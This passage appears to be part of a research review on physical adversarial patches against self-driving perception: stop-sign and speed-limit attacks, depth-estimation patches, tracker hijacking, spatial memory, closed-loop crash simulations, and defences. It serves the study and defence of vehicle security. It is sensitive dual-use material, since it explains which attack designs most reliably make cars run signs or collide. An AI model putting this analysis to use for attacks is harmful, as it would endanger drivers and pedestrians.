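| Tsuruoka and colleagues | 2024 Toyota Yaris and Nissan e-Note | 30 km/h sign hidden or misread | Optimised reflective patch | 20 per car | 60% and 75% |

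An average of these results would mean little, because the teams pursued different goals and chose their patterns differently. Harman's team printed only signs that had already fooled a second classifier, while the rooftop team tested every combination of attack and surrogate it had planned. McAfee's researchers kept changing the stickers while testing them on the cars. The goal in the DiffSign tests was to make a sign appear, which is easier than hiding one from a car with spatial memorisation.

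The published tests may also overstate how often attacks succeed, since a team that failed to fool a car may have had less reason to publish. The rooftop study is an exception, because it reports 28 failed combinations. A test is hard to repeat when the team does not name the car, and even a named model may have received new software since.

### No comparable test of depth estimation

All of these tests concern traffic signs, and none measures whether a pattern changes the distance a production car estimates from a single camera. Even the most realistic attacks on depth estimation, such as the patch Cheng and colleagues tested on a moving BMW, targeted research networks.

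Researchers have attacked other sensing functions of commercial cars. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* cites work by Yan and colleagues, who made a Tesla Model S misjudge the distance to nearby obstacles by interfering with a camera, an ultrasonic sensor and a radar. Ultrasonic sensors and radar measure distance directly, so that result does not establish a weakness in monocular depth estimation. A team from the Chinese company Tencent triggered a Tesla's automatic wipers with noise on a display and created a false lane with stickers on the road, but it did not target depth estimation.

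Testing attacks on depth estimation is harder on a production car than testing attacks on sign recognition, because the car does not normally show the driver its distance estimates. Researchers would have to infer the error from the car's behaviour, for example by comparing when it brakes for a soft dummy vehicle with and without an adversarial patch. If the car also used radar, normal braking would not show that the camera's estimate was correct.

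## From a wrong frame to a wrong driving decision

A car may still stop for a stop sign that its detector misses in most frames, because several steps separate a camera frame from the brakes. Tracking and memory can fill in missed detections, and maps, radar or lidar may supply what the camera missed. Maps go out of date, so the software cannot ignore a sign just because the map lacks it. The planner then decides whether to brake and how hard. Some of these steps correct an error and others prolong it, so the share of frames in which an attack succeeds can overstate or understate its effect on the car.

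### Tracking

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, analysed a common type of tracker. It starts a track once the detector has found an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track after $R$ frames without a match. While the track exists, a Kalman filter predicts the object's next position from its estimated position and velocity. At 30 frames per second, typical values are $H = 6$ (0.2 seconds) and $R = 60$ (2 seconds).

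To erase a sign that the car is already tracking, an attack must therefore fool the detector in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a frame-level success rate of over 98%. If errors in different frames were independent, an attack with a 98% rate would fool the detector in all 60 frames of a given run only about 30% of the time ($0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$).

An attack that works from far away is easier, because it only has to stop the track from starting. If the detector finds the sign in 20% of frames, again independently, the chance that it finds the sign in six given consecutive frames is $0.2^6$, or about 1 in 16,000. The rule that protects the car from brief false alarms therefore also helps to hide a real sign.

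A tracker can also prolong a brief detection error. In an attack that Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch on a car's rear makes the detector replace the car's real bounding box with a similar one slightly to the side. Because the false box overlaps the existing track, the tracker matches them and estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the detector recovers, the track may have drifted too far to match the real car. The tracker then keeps the false track for up to 2 seconds and doesn't track the real car until the detector has found it in six more frames. A parked car could seem to pull out, or a car ahead could seem to leave the lane.

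In 20 clips from a driving dataset, this attack nearly always succeeded when it altered three consecutive frames. Attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. These were digital changes to recorded video, whereas a printed patch would have to produce the shifted box at the right moment while the camera moves.

### A memory that lasts until the sign

Tracking drops a lost sign within seconds, but spatial memorisation keeps it until the car has passed its position. Wang and colleagues tested for spatial memorisation in the four cars from their rooftop study. They showed each parked car a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where it had been. A car that uses spatial memorisation clears the icon for a stop sign at that point, whereas it displays a speed limit there.

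Cars C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign in all three runs of every setting, even after 60 seconds. C1, which recognises only stop signs, never did. It may still retain a sign for a few seconds, since the shortest gap tested was 20 seconds.

Memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose an attack fails in every frame of the first half of an approach and works in every frame of the second half. Its frame-level success rate is 50%, whether it hides a sign or fakes one. In a car with spatial memorisation, the hiding attack always fails because the car has already stored the real sign, while the appearing attack always succeeds.

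Wang and colleagues express this in a formula. Let $d$ be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. The car travels $vt$ in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ segments, each long enough to store the sign. If the attack works in segment $j$ with probability $x_j$, and the segments are independent, then

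$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - x_j)$$

A hiding attack has to work in every segment, while an appearing attack has to work in at least one. If the success rate is $x$ in each of the $m$ segments, the probability of success is $x^m$ for hiding and $1-(1-x)^m$ for appearing. For $x = 0.8$ and $m = 5$, these are 33% and 99.97%. At equal rates, appearing is always at least as likely to succeed as hiding, because an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

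The approach contains more segments when the car is slower. The table shows the formulas' results for a 30-metre approach with $x = 0.8$ and $t = 1$ second.

| Speed | Segments | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 13.4 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 15 mph | 4.5 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 30 mph | 2.2 | 61% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues then applied the formulas to success rates they had measured with printed stop signs at up to 30 metres. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows their estimates for three hiding attacks, each against the network it targets.

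| Hiding attack | Frame-level success | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 loses so much because its success varies with distance. YOLO v2 missed the altered sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. That one low rate reduces the product of the rates much more than it reduces their average.

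The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Frame by frame, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded about three times as often as the paper's appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack's estimated success rate is 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's. Some refinements also add much less when memory is included. Nesting one pattern inside another raised the frame-level success of an RP2 appearing attack from under 70% to over 80%, but raised its estimated success with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

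Misclassification attacks need a different calculation because the car may read the sign differently at different distances. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the car displays the speed limit it read from closest up; otherwise, it displays the one it read from farthest away.

### Whether memory explains the failed attacks

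Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why only 6.67% of their combinations worked on commercial cars. As support, they cite the similar average success rate, 12.6%, that their formula gives for transferred patterns. But that figure assumes 25 to 35 mph, and the cars on the roof drove at 5 mph. At that speed, even with $t = 1$ second, the average transfer rates give a success probability of about two in a million. Two patterns nevertheless fooled C2 in all three runs. C2's detector may be one that these patterns fool almost every time, which an average over several detectors could hide.

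The formula also treats the segments as independent, but errors in neighbouring segments probably occur together because the print, the light and the network stay the same. With perfect correlation, an attack that has a 0.8 probability of working in each of five segments would hide a sign in 80% of approaches instead of 33%, and fake one in 80% instead of 99.97%. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimates how often appearing attacks do. The rooftop results are consistent with strong correlation, since every combination worked either in all three runs or in none.

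The formula also uses the share of fooled frames as the probability that the car fails to store the sign in a segment, but the true probability depends on the car's storage rule, which manufacturers do not publish. If the car must detect the sign in every frame for one second, an attack that fools 80% of frames would almost always hide it. The same attack would almost never succeed if one detected frame is enough, because a 30-metre approach at 30 mph gives the car about 45 frames at 20 frames per second. The memory experiment shows only that $t$ is at most 1 second for the three cars. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% with $t = 1$ second and 2% with half a second, so the reported 6.6% depends heavily on the range chosen for $t$.

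The results for individual cars suggest that spatial memorisation does not fully explain the outcomes. All six patterns failed against C1, which has no spatial memorisation, and both successes were against C2, which has it. C2 memorises both stop signs and speed limits, so memorisation cannot explain why two stop-sign patterns worked against it but no speed-limit patterns did. Differences between the detectors are a more likely reason.

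The scoring of the stop-sign tests also made memory less important. A hiding attack counted as a failure if the icon appeared at any point before the car reached the sign, so one brief detection could defeat it even in a car that does not store detections. Memory probably matters more for speed limits, which these cars display only as they pass the sign.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

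Whether a car runs a stop sign also depends on when it has to start braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's own movements determine what it sees next. They filmed printed stop signs at the roadside from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them in each range of distances. In the simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. A tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo platform and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, used that output to drive the simulated car.

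They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks had frame-level success rates of up to 71.2%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test attacks on complete systems with real hardware.

Braking distance explains much of the result. At 30 mph, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign carrying the *Seeing isn't Believing* pattern in 90.4% of frames, which was enough to keep the sign in the tracker. Misses at closer range came too late to affect the stop.

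The 71.2% also overstates RP2's effect. It comes from testing RP2 against YOLO v2, which did not detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. On average over the same distance ranges, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues includes the same measurements, which give RP2 its average of 56.8% across 30 metres. YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 49.6% of the time across that distance, so most of RP2's apparent success is due to the detector's short range.

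In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues also redesigned the attacks to suit a braking car. Earlier attacks optimised the pattern for sign sizes drawn evenly from a range, but an approaching car sees the sign small for most of the time. For a sign of width $L$ that appears $s$ pixels wide to a camera with focal length $f$, at constant speed $v$ and $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of size is

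$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

The car therefore records four times as many frames for each pixel the sign grows when the sign is 20 pixels wide as when it is 40. The redesigned attack samples sign sizes in this proportion. It also excludes distances too short for the car to brake in time and distances at which the detector would miss even an unaltered sign.

In six combinations of attack, detector and speed, violations rose from none to an average of about 70%, ranging from 10% to 100%. Frame-level success rose much less, for example from 41.0% to 62.3% for the attack on YOLO v5. Violations depended on where the misses occurred. At 35 mph, the new pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in over 93% of frames at 20 to 35 metres, just before the car had to brake, and the car ran the sign in every run.

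Even the older attacks sometimes succeed. Wang and colleagues tested the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, with trackers that drop a sign after 5 or 6 missed frames. With gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 50% of runs with the 5-frame tracker and 20% with the 6-frame tracker. With firm braking of 6.0 m/s², it always stopped. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 36 metres with gentle braking and 20 metres with firm braking, so a car that brakes gently has to recognise the sign much earlier.

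The simulation dropped detections at random from one frame to the next, a weakness it shares with the memory formula. Real misses probably cluster, which would cause longer gaps and perhaps more violations. The patterns also came from white-box attacks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

Hiding pedestrians was more dangerous in the same simulator. An existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The comparison did not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it does not show how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

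For an appearing attack, one detection may be enough to bring up an icon but not to stop the car. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* compared its own fake stop sign, DiffSign, with three others in CARLA, in ten runs each. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for the others, which the paper attributes to range. In outdoor tests with YOLO v3, DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres, while the fake sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only from about 15 metres, even though it was computed on that network. The memory formula gives the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack an 87.6% chance of success, so a high value does not mean that a car will brake.

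### When a wrong distance leads to a crash

No published closed-loop test appears to combine a printed pattern, a monocular depth network and a radar or lidar. Existing tests each cover part of this setup.

Averaging over successive frames helps mainly against errors that vary from frame to frame. Averaging ten independent errors of about 8 metres reduces the typical error to 2.5 metres, but if a patch adds 8 metres in every frame, the average is still 8 metres too large. The patch that Cheng and colleagues drove behind caused an error of about this size and hid the BMW from the 3D detector in most frames. A tracker that had lost the BMW would need several detections in a row to start a new track, so an occasional correct frame might not be enough.

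The benefit of radar and lidar depends on how the software combines them with the camera. Suppose a car is 10 metres ahead. The camera gives 18 metres with an assumed error of 2 metres, and the radar gives 10 metres with an assumed error of 0.5 metres. If the software weights each value by the inverse square of its assumed error, the result is about 10.5 metres. If it treats the two values as separate objects and discards the radar object because the camera does not confirm it, the result is still 18 metres.

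Zhou and colleagues write that lidar or radar can defeat their lens attack, but that a system which still uses the camera's distance estimate may lose accuracy. Their simulated crash did not test this, because the car relied on cameras alone. They stitched together images from three front cameras, with a lens in front of the middle one, and Monodepth2 still misjudged the distance. However, stitching only widens the view and does not triangulate distance.

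Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a car's safeguards more completely in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. They attacked OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In CARLA, they added automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and a simulated driver who could intervene. The attack succeeded in every run of four high-risk scenarios without these safeguards, and in 82.6% of runs with them. The safeguards stopped all attacks that instead used random changes or a standard optimisation method.

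This attacker uses malicious software to alter the live camera image, chooses the most dangerous moment, and recalculates the pattern as the cars move. This is not possible with a printed patch, so the 82.6% figure does not apply to printed patches. OpenPilot's standard simulation also has no radar, so a test that uses it unchanged covers only cases where the distance comes from the camera. The paper mentions an earlier attack that used a printed patch on a truck against a production cruise control system, but describes the patch as large enough for drivers to notice.

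An attack can also mislead a car that uses two cameras to estimate depth. Zhao and colleagues connected five two-camera depth networks to Apollo's perception and planning software. Their full-car texture led to collisions in 62% to 76% of simulated runs, compared with none for ordinary paint or random colours and 4% to 17% for two earlier attacks. In one scene, the simulated car changed lanes 10 metres before an ordinary vehicle, but kept its speed and lane behind the textured one and hit it. The team had computed the texture for two-camera networks, so these rates are weak evidence about patches made for a single camera. The results also do not show whether lidar or radar would have prevented the crashes, because they do not compare cars with and without those sensors.

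## Defences and how far they have been tested physically

Tracking, memory and extra sensors limit some attacks, although they mainly serve other purposes. Researchers have also designed defences specifically against adversarial patterns, but few have tested them on printed patterns. A strict test also includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the pattern to evade it.

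### Filtering the image

The simplest defences alter every image slightly before the network receives it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds colours to fewer shades, a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and random noise masks small differences. Cheng and colleagues also tried an autoencoder. This network is trained to reproduce ordinary street images and is supposed to filter out anything unlike them.

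Filters work best against faint changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who optimises a patch for printing has already prepared it for blur, noise and colour loss. The patch in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* largely withstood such filters, and so did *APARATE*. Guesmi and colleagues report that *APARATE* still caused an average error of 0.2 on their normalised scale after compression, noise or blurring, and that the median filter also made depth estimates much worse on images without a patch.

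These tests were digital and applied the filters to finished patches. An attacker who knew about a filter could include it among the random changes used in expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Finding and masking the patch

Other defences try to locate the patch and remove it, for example by painting it black. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such methods on 94,000 images with patches meant to hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 out of 100. The three best methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76.

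PAD took about 30 seconds per image and NutNet took 71 milliseconds. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, so even NutNet could not check every frame on the team's hardware.

Zheng and colleagues also filmed 30 types of printed patch with a phone, from 3 to 9 metres away and at five light levels. Defences that had worked digitally generally worked on the prints, but they did worst when the camera was within 30° of head-on to the patch, which is how a car's camera usually sees the vehicle ahead. PAD did worse than many of the others because it mistook people for patches and removed them. The benchmark did not include traffic signs, but a patch detector might make the same mistake with them because they are also small, colourful prints.

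Adaptive attacks defeated several defences. LGS, which smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes, failed against patches optimised to be smooth. Attackers also easily bypassed SAC, the fastest method. PAD held up best, partly because its large segmentation model makes it hard for attackers to compute how to change the patch. That model probably also contributes to PAD's long running time.

Patch detectors also depend on their training examples. SAC's precision against an unfamiliar cloak pattern rose from 4.2 to 71.3 after retraining on a wider range of patches that still excluded the cloak. Another method, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same pattern.

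*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) inserts its own patch into the image to expose an attack, and its test data include printed adversarial patches. The defender can randomise the inserted patch's pattern and position, which should make the defence harder for an attacker to prepare for, but the main comparison used a fixed zebra patch in the centre.

### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result for certain images. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides such a proof for any image classifier. It moves a square mask across the image in steps of $s$ pixels. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide, a mask of width

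$$m = p + s - 1$$

covers the whole patch in at least one position, wherever the attacker puts it.

The software classifies the image once with the mask in each position. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If not, it takes each mask position that produced a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. If a minority label stays the same wherever the second mask is placed, the software outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

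Suppose the classifier labels a clean sign correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one mask covers the patch completely. With that mask in place, the label is correct, and adding a second mask does not change it. A wrong label can only arise while part of the patch is visible, so it changes when a second mask covers the patch. The software therefore always outputs the correct label. The proof makes no assumption about the patch's pattern, so it also holds against attackers who know the defence.

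Checking the condition requires a clean image and its true label. Developers can therefore measure how many test images meet it, but they cannot check whether the guarantee applies to a sign that a car encounters on the road.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the guarantee applied to almost no traffic signs with a normally trained classifier. A mask over the centre can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80. They therefore trained the classifier on signs covered by the same pairs of masks. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on 2,000 images of German signs.

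| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Guaranteed correct | With patch, no defence | With patch and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The full defence has an error rate of 6.3% on clean signs, compared with 0.8% for an undefended classifier. It also requires up to 666 classifier runs per image, or about 20,000 per second for one sign at 30 frames per second.

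The guarantee covers a single square patch that takes up 2.4% of the image. If a 60-centimetre sign fills the image, the patch can be about 9 centimetres wide. Most sticker attacks on signs use larger or multiple stickers. Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the sign. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches computed against the undefended classifier. Their method also assumes that an earlier step has found and cropped the sign.

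*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to detectors. For each of a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the image, the software blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. It adds any objects found this way to those found in the full image. If some line separates the patch from enough of the object for the detector to recognise it, the patch cannot hide the object. The guarantee is only that a box with the right label will cover part of the object.

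*ObjectSeeker* lowered performance on clean images by about 1%. However, a dividing line must cross a sign to separate a sticker from the rest of it. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a 60-centimetre sign 20 metres away is only about 22 pixels wide, so few lines would cross it. *ObjectSeeker* also does not protect against appearing attacks, because it keeps a false sign found in any part of the image. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, it reached a precision of 69 with YOLO v3 and one patch, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no guarantee.

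### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled correctly, to the training data. Labelling is straightforward for signs, because a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024), a classifier trained this way correctly classified 95.8% of clean signs, but only 67.5% of signs with four digital stickers computed to fool it.

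Self-supervised depth networks train without measured distances as the correct answer. They learn by rebuilding one camera view from another, so simply adding adversarial patterns to these views during training could lead them to estimates that are stable but wrong.

Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, avoided this problem by keeping the pattern out of the images being compared. The team, which included several designers of the BMW patch, pasted a flat picture of a car into two views of the same street, 5 to 10 metres from the camera. They added an adversarial pattern to a copy of the first view and had the network estimate depth from that copy. They then used the estimate to reconstruct the clean first view from the clean second view. If the pattern made the car seem farther away, the car's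 pixels ended up in the wrong place. Training the network to reduce this mismatch taught it to ignore the pattern.

The training patterns could change up to a tenth of the car's pixels, each by any amount, as a printed patch can. The team then computed new attacks against both the original and the retrained Monodepth2, with the car 5 to 30 metres away. The table shows the average change in estimated depth.

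| Attack on the car's image | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a tenth of the pixels | 6.08 m | 0.25 m |
| Any change to a third of the pixels | 9.99 m | 0.52 m |
| Patch in the centre, a tenth of the area | 2.71 m | 0.39 m |
| Change of up to 20% of the brightness range to every pixel | 17.10 m | 3.46 m |

The average error on ordinary images rose only from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. Protection was weaker for objects not used in training. Attacks on three other cars and a traffic barrier caused errors of 0.65 to 1.62 metres, compared with 4.26 to 6.38 metres on the original network.

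Measured depth would not necessarily have worked better as a training target. When the team trained the network with it, the first attack in the table still caused an error of 0.75 metres.

Cheng and colleagues also ran both networks on footage of a moving car with a printed patch. The original network's depth map had a hole where the car was, while the retrained network's map showed the car intact. They report no error figures for this test. Both networks processed the same footage, so the test does not show how the retrained one would cope with a printed patch designed to fool it. The team argues that digital attacks are stronger than printed ones, so a defence that works against digital attacks will also work on the road. This is plausible for patches like those used in training, but not for different kinds of attack, such as a texture over the whole car.

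Training on simulated bad weather, without adversarial examples, may provide some protection. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the full-car texture 3D2Fool had far less effect on the weather-trained Robustdepth than on Monodepth2. Random colours also had much less effect on Robustdepth, so it may just react less to unusual surfaces in general. The team tested Robustdepth only in simulation and did not compare it with the same network trained without weather effects.

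### Checks outside the network

A car can also check the network's output against other information. Requiring agreement between frames filters out brief false detections but, like tracking, also makes a real sign easier to hide.

Maps can reveal that the camera system has missed a permanent stop sign. They help less against a false sign, because a sign that isn't on the map could be a real temporary one.

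The software could check a depth estimate against the object's size in the image. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 108 pixels tall at 10 metres and 60 pixels tall at 18 metres. If the depth network places a 108-pixel-tall car 18 metres away, the car would have to be 2.7 metres tall. Cheng and colleagues used this relation to measure errors in their road test, but not as a defence. The check requires a detector that still finds the car and an approximate value for the car's true height.

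### Changing the signs

Road authorities could also make signs harder to attack. *RED* (Yang, 2024) replaces plain sign backgrounds with coloured grids, so that even a small part of a sign reveals its type. The classifier labels many small parts separately and takes a majority vote, so a patch can influence only the votes from parts where it is visible. On ordinary US signs, voting lowered accuracy without an attack from 99% to 82%, but with the redesigned signs it stayed at 99%.

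Yang printed eight redesigned signs and photographed each about 50 times in different places, weather and light. Accuracy was 93% to 99% with patches covering 10% or 30% of the image, including several small patches designed to defeat the voting. Yang describes printing the signs but not the patches, which may have been added to the photographs afterwards.

Shua and colleagues made smaller changes, replacing the symbols on seven European signs and recolouring them. Together with adversarial training, this raised accuracy under digital attacks with the four stickers from 67.5% to 83.9%, and clean accuracy from 95.8% to 97.1%. In a user study, 108 participants recognised 93% of the redesigned signs and 94% of the ordinary ones.

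Either design would require new signs and retraining the models in cars. Old signs would remain on the road for years, and an attacker could target them.

The table compares the main tests.

| Defence | Cost on clean images | Printed or outdoor test | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for depth networks | Median filter harms depth estimates | None | Not tested |
| Finding and masking patches | Some methods remove people; often slow | Printed patches at 3–9 m | Several methods fail |
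| *PatchCleanser* with mask training | Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7% | None | Covered by the guarantee |
| *ObjectSeeker* | About 1% | None | Covered by the guarantee |
| Adversarial training for depth | Error rises from 2.13 to 2.16 m | Road footage, pictures only | Tested digitally |
| Coloured grids on signs | None measured | Printed signs outdoors | Patches designed against the voting |
| New symbols and colours | None; accuracy rises | None | Tested digitally |

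### Memory helps only against hiding

When a car keeps detected signs in memory, a defence against hiding attacks needs to restore detection only once, for long enough that the car stores the sign. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against appearing attacks must block the false sign throughout the approach.

Suppose a vehicle has five independent chances to store a sign during an approach. A defence that restores a hidden sign with 30% probability each time succeeds in 83% of approaches ($1 - 0.7^5$), because it needs to work only once. A defence that blocks a false sign with 90% probability each time succeeds in only 59% ($0.9^5$), because it must work all five times. Correlated errors would narrow the gap.

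How much computation a defence needs also depends on whether the attack hides a real sign or creates a false one. A slow method that checks a few frames per second could still reveal a hidden sign, if it does so early enough for the car to brake. With a false sign, the attack could succeed in any frame the method skips.

### How manufacturers have responded

Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars they tested, including C2, in which two patterns had defeated stop-sign recognition. They mention no reply or fix in their account of the disclosure. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras handled the altered signs, but this does not show whether the company had added a defence or simply improved its recognition of digits.
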